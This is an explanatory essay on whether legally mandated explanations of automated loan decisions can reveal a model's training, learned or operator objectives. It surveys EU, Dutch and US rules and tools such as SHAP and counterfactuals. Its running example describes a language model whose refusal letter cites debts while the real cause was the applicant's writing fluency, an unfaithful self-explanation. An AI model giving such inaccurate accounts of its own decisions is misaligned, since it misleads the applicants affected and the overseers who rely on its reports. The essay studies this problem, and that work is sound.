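# Can mandated explanations reveal what an AI system is optimising for?

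## What would it mean to reveal what an AI system is optimising for?

A mandated explanation is an account of an automated decision that the law requires someone to give, usually to the person affected. Several legal regimes now impose such duties. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, lists the European Union's AI Act and its data protection regulation among them. An applicant who knows why a bank turned her down can correct an error or contest the decision. A more ambitious aim is for explanations to show outsiders what the system is optimising for. To optimise is to search among options for those that score highest on some measure, and in an ordinary commercial system that measure could be any of several things.

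An invented lender makes personal loans of a few thousand pounds. Applicants fill in a form with their income, debts and job, and add a few sentences on what they need the money for. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes the form and returns "approve" or "refuse". When it refuses, it also writes a letter giving the reasons. A roofer whose existing repayments take up a third of his income applies for £8,000 to buy a van. The system refuses him, and the reason in the letter is that his repayments are high relative to his income.

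### Four things the system could be optimising for

The operator's purpose is what the lender wants from the system. If the lender wants profit, that is different from wanting few defaults, since a borrower who pays late and runs up charges may earn the lender more than one who repays early. The purpose can also change. A lender about to sell its loan book may want only borrowers with spotless records for six months. Because the purpose is found in board papers and managers' intentions rather than in the model, someone who fully understood the model's internals might find no trace of it.

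The training objective is the loss or reward that the training procedure adjusts the model to improve. A language model has already been trained on several objectives before a lender trains it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers usually start by training a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of examples. They then refine it, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. The lender then trains it further on past loans. The reward is 1 if the model approves a loan that the borrower kept up for twelve months or refuses one that went bad in that time, and 0 otherwise.

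That reward was the closest approximation to profit that the lender could compute from its records, but it is a rough one. It counts a loan that defaults in month thirty as a success, and it gives a £500 loan the same weight as a £10,000 one. It also leaves out people whom the lender turned away in the past, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

A model that scores well on its training objective may still be pursuing something else, or nothing. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". They use the term "base objective" for the criterion that the training procedure uses to choose between possible models. Sometimes the resulting model itself searches through options and picks among them by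 its own criterion, which they call the mesa-objective. Programmers write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores on the training data.

Their toy case is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different reward, 1 for reaching anything red, would have given identical scores in all of those mazes, so the scores cannot distinguish between the two rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, or it may head just as skilfully for the red objects.

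Something similar could happen at the lender. Past borrowers who wrote fluent statements of purpose repaid somewhat more often, perhaps because more of them had steady office jobs. In training, the model learned to favour fluent writers, and on the old loans this scored nearly as well as tracking ability to repay. Then applicants start using chatbots to write their statements. Fluency no longer indicates much about an applicant, but the model still favours it. This puts the roofer at a disadvantage, because he wrote his own three sentences in a language he learned as an adult.

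A model's learned objective is what it tends to bring about once trained. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and explicitly represents the objective it scores them by. Behaviour alone does not settle whether a system does this, because it depends on internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and its designer optimised it for that, but the cap itself optimises nothing. The loan model may likewise be a collection of rules of thumb with no goal represented anywhere. Such a system still has what they call a behavioural objective, the one its behaviour appears to serve, or more formally the one that a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. "Learned objective" is closer to this looser notion than to the mesa-objective, which a trained optimiser represents explicitly, so the term applies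 even where the model represents no goal. A behavioural objective can be uninformative, since a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap, and a sufficiently messy loan model's might be a long list of habits.

Finally, the lender can set a goal in the prompt, the text it places in front of every application. The prompt might instruct the model to assess whether the applicant can afford the repayments, to treat applicants alike and to write politely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often give AI agents (systems that plan and act with limited supervision) their goals in natural language like this. A prompt is easy to inspect, and the lender can rewrite it quickly without retraining the model. But the lender can ask the model to assess affordability when its real aim is profit. The model may also follow the prompt imperfectly. Its tendency to approve fluent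 writers came from training, and an instruction to treat applicants alike may not override it. The framework of Hubinger and colleagues deals with objectives that arise in training, so it has no separate place for a goal set afterwards in a prompt.

The roofer's case shows how all of these can differ. He would have made the lender money over four years, so approving him would have served the operator's purpose. Past borrowers with his figures mostly got through their first twelve months, so approval also fit the training objective. He can afford the repayments, so he met the criterion in the prompt. Only the learned tendency to approve fluent writers counted against him.

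In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the outer alignment problem is the mismatch between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is the mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, like the lender's twelve-month cut-off, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data, as with fluency.

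### How the decision and the letter come about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Each run passes through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, distinguishes two places where the reasoning can happen. It can happen inside the layers, in numerical values (the hidden activations) that never appear as text, or the model can write out the steps and use earlier ones as a kind of external memory for later ones. If the lender's model returns only the word "refuse", all the work took place in the activations.

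A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and elicited it by including a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers now also train models to produce these steps without worked examples. For the roofer, the chain of thought might list his income, add up his debts, consider whether a van would raise his earnings, and end with a refusal.

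The order in which the text appears matters here. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable models for mobile networks, expresses it as a formula. With $x$ for the input (the application), $t$ for the written reasoning and $y$ for the decision,

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

The model produces the reasoning from the application, and then the decision from both. So the reasoning can shape the decision, but the application can also affect it directly, because $x$ appears in the last term as well. The roofer's clumsy sentences can therefore push the decision towards refusal without leaving any trace in $t$. They can also bias the reasoning itself, for example towards a gloomier view of his debts, without being mentioned in it.

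If the lender instead requests an explanation after the decision, the model produces an explanation $e$ with probability $p(e \mid x, y)$. The decision is already fixed, so $e$ cannot have helped to cause it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes such an explanation as one more output, conditioned on a text that includes the original answer, and not as a trace of the model's activations. The paper argues that people who complain that language models cannot explain themselves assume that explaining means tracing a mechanism, whereas a justification can also be correct because it fits how the subject matter works. This is a fair point about justifications, since high repayments do make default more likely and a human loan officer might have written the roofer the same sentence. But the sentence would be just as correct whatever had led to the decision, so it does little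 to show what the system is optimising for.

A self-explanation is a model's own account of the reasons for its answer, written either before or after the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, count chain of thought as one kind, along with lists of the input words that mattered most and statements of what change to the input would have altered the answer. A lender that owes its applicants reasons could trim the chain of thought into a letter or have the model write a new explanation, and the roofer could not tell which he had received.

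### Convincing reasons and true ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the output.

The roofer's letter is plausible because it is short, cites a real figure, and gives a reason that lenders give every day. Its statements of fact are also correct, a property Herrera calls truthfulness and distinguishes from both plausibility and faithfulness. But the letter is unfaithful, because the system would still have refused him if his debts had been halved, and would have approved him with the same debts if his three sentences had been smoother.

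*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer test, which divides faithfulness into four requirements. The stated reasons must affect the outcome (causal relevance) and include every critical cause (completeness). The conclusion must rest on those reasons and not on some ulterior factor (causal dependence), and the reasoning must meet ordinary standards such as those of logic or law (soundness). The letter fails every requirement except soundness, which is the only one the roofer can check by reading the letter. Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness, and Barez and colleagues qualify it themselves, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then have to report the bad reasoning.

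A faithful letter to the roofer might have read "we refused your application because your statement was awkwardly written". No applicant would accept that as a good reason, and the lender's lawyers would object to it even more. Suppose the lender tries to improve its letters by having staff rate them and training the model on the ratings. The staff can reward only plausibility because, as Jacovi and Goldberg explain, people cannot judge the faithfulness of an explanation by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Plausibility also varies with the reader, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A credit officer who knows that the lender approves many people with a third of their income committed might find the roofer's letter strange, but the roofer has no other cases to compare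 it with.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and assumes the model relied on those reasons. An explanation only approximates the reasoning it describes, so it always loses something. They therefore propose asking whether it is faithful enough for its use, given the particular model, task or range of inputs. A modest standard for a refusal letter would be that it names whatever tipped the decision. Even that is hard to check, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the results can differ between tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

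### From one letter to an objective

If a regulator reads the roofer's letter to learn what the lender's system is optimising for, she has two gaps to cross.

One gap is between the stated reasons and the computation behind this single decision. The letter gives debts as the reason, but the computation depended on prose. Models can omit such influences from their stated reasons, and only experiments can establish how often they do.

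The other gap is between the reasons for one decision and the objective behind all the model's decisions. Suppose the lender acquires a perfect instrument and sends the roofer a completely faithful letter, which gives the fluency of his statement as the deciding factor. The regulator now knows why he did not get the loan, but she cannot tell which of two objectives the model has, because both fit the refusal. The model may use fluency as a rough sign of who will repay, in which case it would rely on fluency less if the form contained better signs, or it may select fluent writers regardless of how they repay.

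Narrowing one gap does not narrow the other. If researchers made every self-explanation perfectly faithful, the regulator would still have to infer the system's objective from single decisions. An auditor with access to all of the lender's files might notice that approvals follow fluency across thousands of applications, even without seeing a faithful letter.

How much the regulator has to infer also depends on which objective she wants to know. She can ask the lender for the prompt and for the training objective, at least for the lender's own round of training, since somebody there had to write the reward down. She would probably learn more about the operator's purpose from board papers than from any account of one refusal. The lender has no file containing the learned objective, so she would have to infer it from the letters or other evidence.

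## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

A lender's duty to explain a refusal depends on where the applicant applied. Suppose the invented lender also has branches in Rotterdam and Ohio, and the same language model refuses the roofer at both. In Rotterdam he can demand meaningful information about the logic of the decision, while in Ohio the lender must tell him the principal reasons for it. Legislators wrote both rules long before anyone used a language model to decide on loans. The European Union's later AI Act adds a right to be told what part the system played.

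### Which decisions count as automated

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law permits it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

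Article 22 does not mention explanations. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much of a right this creates, and *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still calls the requirement controversial.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 contain the binding rules. For decisions under Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Under both, the company must provide the information without being asked, usually before there is any decision to explain, so the information can only be general. The lender might tell every applicant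 that it considers income, debts and the statement of purpose. Article 15 lets the roofer ask, after the refusal, what happened in his case.

The three articles impose this duty for Article 22 decisions "at least in those cases", so it is debatable whether a company ever has to explain the logic of other decisions. A company that wants to avoid explaining therefore has a reason to say that a human made the decision, or that somebody else did.

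A bank refused a loan to a person known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers took the decisions. If that had been right, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank that took the decision had not calculated the score.

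The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as a mere preparatory step would create a risk of circumvention (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

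The case involved a score that one company passed to another. Applying the ruling to a model inside a single lender, whose staff sign off on whatever the model returns, would extend it, but the court's worry seems to apply equally there. If loan officers in Rotterdam confirm nearly every refusal, their signatures do little to protect the roofer.

In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published the results of a check on 29 debt collection agencies. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), the agencies use AI and information from social media, public registers and other sources to estimate the chance of collecting a debt, and some decisions were fully automated. The AP said that agencies often do not know which rules apply and that prohibited automated decisions are probably already widespread. It told the sector to involve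 a human in decisions with serious consequences and to explain clearly to debtors how it uses algorithms. The agencies' trade body accepted the principle but said it could not judge whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Dutch government objected that some amendments went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the negotiations as still contested in April 2026. A separate Omnibus law has since postponed parts of the AI Act but did not amend Article 22.

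### What the explanation must contain

The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean almost anything from a sentence to the source code. The CJEU narrowed the meaning in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so knowing it did not help her understand the refusal. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic, and the court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what the firm should disclose.

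According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The word "actually" rules out a general account of how the company scores people if it treated this customer differently, as well as a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The roofer's letter, which gives his debts as the reason when his prose was decisive, would fail this requirement in Rotterdam if someone could show it was false.

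The explanation must also be intelligible. Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in full is enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender might tell the roofer that it would have approved him with the same debts but a more polished paragraph about the van.

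These two demands are easy to reconcile for a scorecard with ten entries, but they conflict for a language model. A complete record of the model's arithmetic would be faithful but impossible for anyone to read, while the letter is readable but false. A company could try to satisfy the court with a simplified account that is close enough to the truth, which is roughly what Jacovi and Goldberg recommend for explanations in general. But the court did not specify how close the account must be or how the person receiving it could check.

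According to Helbing, the explanation is meant to let the person check that the data are correct and that the company processed them lawfully. This modest aim suits an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts, but it gives a court little reason to require an explanation of what a scoring model tends to favour across all its cases.

The ruling may help regulators more than applicants. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. If the lender argued that its training reward was both part of the logic and a secret, a regulator could see the formula even if the roofer never did.

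### The Dutch view of language models

The AP has gone further than the court in saying which systems a company can explain at all. In April 2026 it opened a consultation on 31 pages of draft guidance, *The right to an explanation in automated decision-making*, which covers decisions under Article 22. PPC Land and a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), describe the draft.

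It distinguishes between a general and a specific explanation. Every organisation must offer the general explanation, normally before it makes any decision, and this covers the categories of data and their overall weighting. The organisation must give the specific explanation when the person requests it. This must include the personal data that served as factors in the decision, the relationship between the data and the outcome, and the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this case and any intermediate scores. The organisation has one month to respond, which it can extend by up to two months for complex requests.

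How feasible this is depends on the model, and the draft places models on a scale from insightful to opaque. At the insightful end are small decision trees, small regression models and systems with a limited number of rules. The AP's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen:

$$\text{price} = 100{,}000 + 5{,}000 \times \text{surface area in square metres}.$$

The house-price model adds exactly €5,000 for each extra square metre, whatever the size of the house. The AP says such a model is easy to follow because it has three properties. It is linear, so changes in the input produce proportionate changes in the output. It is monotone, so more space never lowers the price. And few of its factors interact. A loan model would not be monotone if a higher income helped an applicant up to a point but counted as suspicious beyond it.

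The middle of the scale covers models that an organisation can make transparent with some work: large decision trees, regressions with many variables and, in some cases, neural networks. For these, the AP discusses techniques that estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, or that find changes to the data that would have reversed it. It is cautious about both, citing an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected. Organisations may have to add information themselves.

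The AP sees no technique that gives a sufficient explanation for opaque models. These are non-linear and non-monotone systems, often with many inputs, and no current method can recover how they get from input to output. An organisation that wants to use one for automated decisions must determine beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain. The lender's language model has all these properties. If the AP keeps this position, it is hard to see how the lender could lawfully let the model decide alone.

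In the draft, the AP also does not accept a language model's account of itself as a valid explanation under the GDPR, on the ground that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. The AP's example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 times 3 is 9. That explanation is correct, but it describes the answer rather than the system. The AP also cites a 2024 academic paper for the claim that language models cannot explain themselves.

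That claim is stronger than the AP needs. Its legal point requires only that a correct justification need not describe the procedure "actually applied". Whether models can report on their own workings to some limited extent is an empirical question, and an authority whose rule assumes they can't may have to revisit it. The square root example also concerns an explanation given after the answer, and the lender could reply that a chain of thought comes before it. That is a better argument, but a chain of thought can also leave out the influence of the roofer's awkward sentences.

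Much of the rest of the draft is about wording. The AP rejects "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" as a reason for refusing a loan and prefers a plain statement that the amount requested had the most significant impact. It recommends giving a short overview first, then details for those who want them. It also tells organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly" because they are unclear, relying on a judgment of an Amsterdam court. This advice is hard to reconcile with the AP's doubts about the techniques. If a lender has only an estimate of what decided the outcome, "may" is accurate, and a firm sentence would convey more certainty than the lender has.

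The draft offers one case in which an explanation worked. An automated system turned down a man in Finland for a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the money if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not have guessed these two factors from the refusal, and the reply led to a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. The explanation worked because someone could establish what the system had done with his data, whereas the roofer's lender might answer the same request with only another plausible letter.

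The AP's guidance is not final. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a conference workshop in May 2026, the AP planned to publish it later that year.

### Newer European duties

A company can avoid many of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by giving a human a real part in the decision. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is harder to avoid this way, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final choice. The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. He can also give his own view and request a review. The national laws that implement the directive must apply from 20 November 2026.

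This addition would help the roofer, since the lender could no longer answer that a member of staff had the last word. It is less clear that he would get a truer explanation, because "clear and comprehensible" describes how an explanation reads. One could argue that a false account explains nothing and so cannot comply, but the article has no equivalent of the court's phrase "actually applied".

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, meaning one that the act lists in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making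 procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right.

A lender could describe the system's role without explaining how the system reached its recommendation. It might say that the model recommended refusing the application, and that an employee reviewed the recommendation and agreed. It could then list the loan amount, the roofer's income and his debts as the main elements of the decision. This seems to fit the article's wording fairly well, but it doesn't indicate that the recommendation depended on prose style.

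It is also uncertain when people can rely on Article 86. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the act sets no separate date for Article 86. The Omnibus has postponed duties for high-risk systems, including the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some organisations must carry out. *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*, an article from the Dutch computer users' association HCC, says that duty now starts in December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Anyone who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 would probably have to argue about whether any system yet legally counted as high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan around.

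### Principal reasons in the United States

For decades, American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and it puts more weight on the accuracy of those reasons. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender cannot simply refer to internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

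The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. The roofer's statement of purpose is a similar factor. His letter in Ohio would break the rule, although its wording is very close to "excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason listed on the regulation's sample form.

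Still, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Similarly, the Ohio branch might write "statement of purpose" and leave the roofer to assume that it disapproved of loans for vans.

The commentary also allows different ways of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. One way is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for debts and 12 for time in his job. People who only just passed averaged 18 and 15, so his larger shortfall is on debts (8 points, against 3 for time in his job). All applicants averaged 20 and 26, so on that comparison his larger shortfall is on time in his job (14 points, against 10 for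 debts). A notice rarely gives more than four reasons, so when a score uses dozens of factors, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

Both methods assume that the system awards points factor by factor. A language model does not, so the lender would first need some way to divide the model's output among the parts of the application. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, said that a creditor may not use a model so complex that the creditor cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A creditor that relies on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision, must be able to validate that approximation, and this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. In a second circular in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against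 ticking the closest reason on the sample form when it was not the actual reason.

The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, which may give its views on algorithms less weight, but this does little to help a lender that cannot tell why its model refused someone. The requirement to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, and the circulars were only guidance on how to apply it.

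California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology reach beyond credit. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and lending when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If a consumer asks, a business must state the specific purpose for which it used the technology, give information about the technology's logic, and explain how it used the output to reach the decision. The regulations may have little effect on loans, because the underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that lenders hold under a federal financial privacy law.

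Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required more explanation of individual decisions. After an adverse decision, a company would have had to state the principal reasons, how much the system contributed, and in what way. The state postponed the law before it took effect. Its newer act on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027.

### Whether anyone must name the objective

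The duties differ most in what must be explained. None is written in terms of training or learned objectives, but some require a statement of purpose.

| Duty | What the explanation covers | Must it be accurate? | Must it name an objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Logic, significance and consequences | Yes, under the 2025 ruling | The purposes of the processing |
| Dutch draft guidance on the GDPR | Factors, weights, steps and their link to the outcome | Yes, and a model's own account does not suffice | "The objective pursued by the algorithm" |
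| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Logic, risks and effects on the decision | Not expressly | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | No |
| Regulation B | Principal reasons | Yes, expressly | No |
| California regulations | Logic, output and its use | Not expressly | The specific purpose of the use |

Besides its requirement about logic, the GDPR requires a company to specify why it processes personal data, even when no automated decision takes place. The lender could comply by writing "to assess your creditworthiness". California requires a specific purpose, so a business there could not give a generic one such as improving its services. Both rules concern the purpose that the operator puts in writing, which may be only part of its actual purpose. The lender's statement would be true even if it also hoped to profit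 from late payment charges.

The debt collectors show how much can depend on the wording. Metro describes their systems both as estimating whether people can pay and as calculating the chance of successful collection. The two can differ: someone with no money who would borrow from his sister to end the phone calls scores low on ability to pay and high on likely collection. He would want to know which one the agency was estimating, but an agency could mention only ability to pay because it sounds more respectable.

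The Dutch draft comes closest to a duty to reveal what a system is optimising for. According to Hogan Lovells, the AP reads "logic" broadly, and the explanation should cover the algorithm's objective, procedures and variables, as well as the data. This is sensible for hand-written rules, because the programmer chose the objective and can look it up. For a trained model, "objective" is ambiguous, and the lender could answer with its commercial purpose, the prompt or the training reward.

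It would stretch the court's ruling, which was about how a firm used one customer's data, to read its "actually applied" together with the AP's "objective pursued" and require the lender to report the learned objective instead. The lender does not know that objective, so it would probably turn to the training reward and tell the roofer that the algorithm's objective is repayment over the first twelve months. He could not object that this was false, but it would not help him find out that the model favours people who write well.

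## What do feature scores and counterfactuals show about a decision?

The lender's Ohio branch must tell the roofer the principal reasons it refused him, but its model does not award points that staff could compare. Several tools can estimate how much each fact in an application mattered by rerunning the model on altered versions and recording how the output changes. They therefore need no access to the model's internals and don't use anything it writes about itself. For this lender, the output would be the probability that the model answers "approve", which the software already computes.

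### Dividing a score among the facts

SHAP divides credit for a model's output among the facts in an application, known as features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant has an 80% chance of approval and the roofer has a 50% chance, and that he differs from the average applicant only in his debts and his statement of purpose. SHAP divides the 30-point difference between those two features.

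To do this, the tool adds the facts one at a time. Applicants with the roofer's debts average 74%, and applicants with a statement like his average 60%. If the tool adds his debts first, they account for 6 points and the statement for the other 24. If it adds the statement first, the statement accounts for 20 and the debts for 10. The order is arbitrary, so the Shapley value averages the two results, which gives 8 points for the debts and 22 for the statement.

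The same procedure works for any number of facts. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the average output when the tool knows only the features in $S$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

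Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with a uniqueness proof. They set three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. The proof doesn't establish that an applicant would want to know a quantity with these properties.

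SHAP values also take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the software usually samples them. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent, which means combining the roofer's debts with other people's incomes. Some of the resulting applicants are implausible, such as one who earns £1,500 a month and repays £2,000, but the model's output for them still affects the roofer's scores.

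Even so, SHAP would improve on the roofer's letter, which gave his debts as the reason. It would give his statement nearly three times as much weight as his debts. But SHAP would treat the whole statement as one feature, so it would not show whether what he said about the van or the way he wrote counted against him.

LIME can weight individual words in the statement. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate a complicated model with a simple one around a single case. For a text, the tool makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting variants closer to the original more heavily and giving only a few words a weight. The explanation it returns is the list of those words with their weights.

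Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on posts outside its training data. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this, but anyone who saw the list of words could tell that the program would do badly elsewhere.

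The roofer's problem would be harder to find this way. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches in the image can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Fluency is likewise a property of the whole sentence. An awkward sentence is still awkward after the tool deletes some of its words, so the tool might spread small weights over a dozen harmless words.

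### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a person was refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have got it with an income of £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change to get a better result next time.

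They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes only how the output depends on facts about the applicant, and that dependence need not make sense. They mention someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. If a lender's model gave Capricorns higher scores, the lender could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in early January.

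Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application, but no single run could confirm that 8 points is the right score for the roofer's debts. Counterfactuals also fit what the European court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

But most refusals have many true counterfactuals. The lender might have approved the loan if the roofer had written a more polished statement, asked for £3,000, or had no debts. Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but to find the smallest change the lender needs a scale for comparing pounds of debt with quality of prose. They leave the choice of scale open and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than one.

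### When either of two facts is enough

Suppose the lender replaces its model with two fixed rules. It refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 30% of income, and it refuses anyone who has been in business for less than two years. A baker fails on both counts. With 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, the outcomes are:

| Facts against her | Either is enough to refuse | Both are needed to refuse |
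|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High repayments only | 1 | 0 |
| New business only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The middle column shows the lender's actual policy. The tool compares the baker with an applicant who has neither problem. Whichever fact it adds first accounts for the whole refusal, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each fact a Shapley value of one half. The baker might conclude that paying off her loan would get her halfway to approval. But if she pays it off and applies again, the lender will still refuse her because her business is new.

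The right-hand column shows a more lenient policy, under which the lender refuses only people with both problems. The first fact the tool adds now changes nothing and the second accounts for the whole refusal, so each fact again gets one half. The scores are the same under both policies, but a counterfactual would distinguish them, because the baker would have to correct both facts to get the loan under the actual policy and only one of them, no matter which, under the lenient policy.

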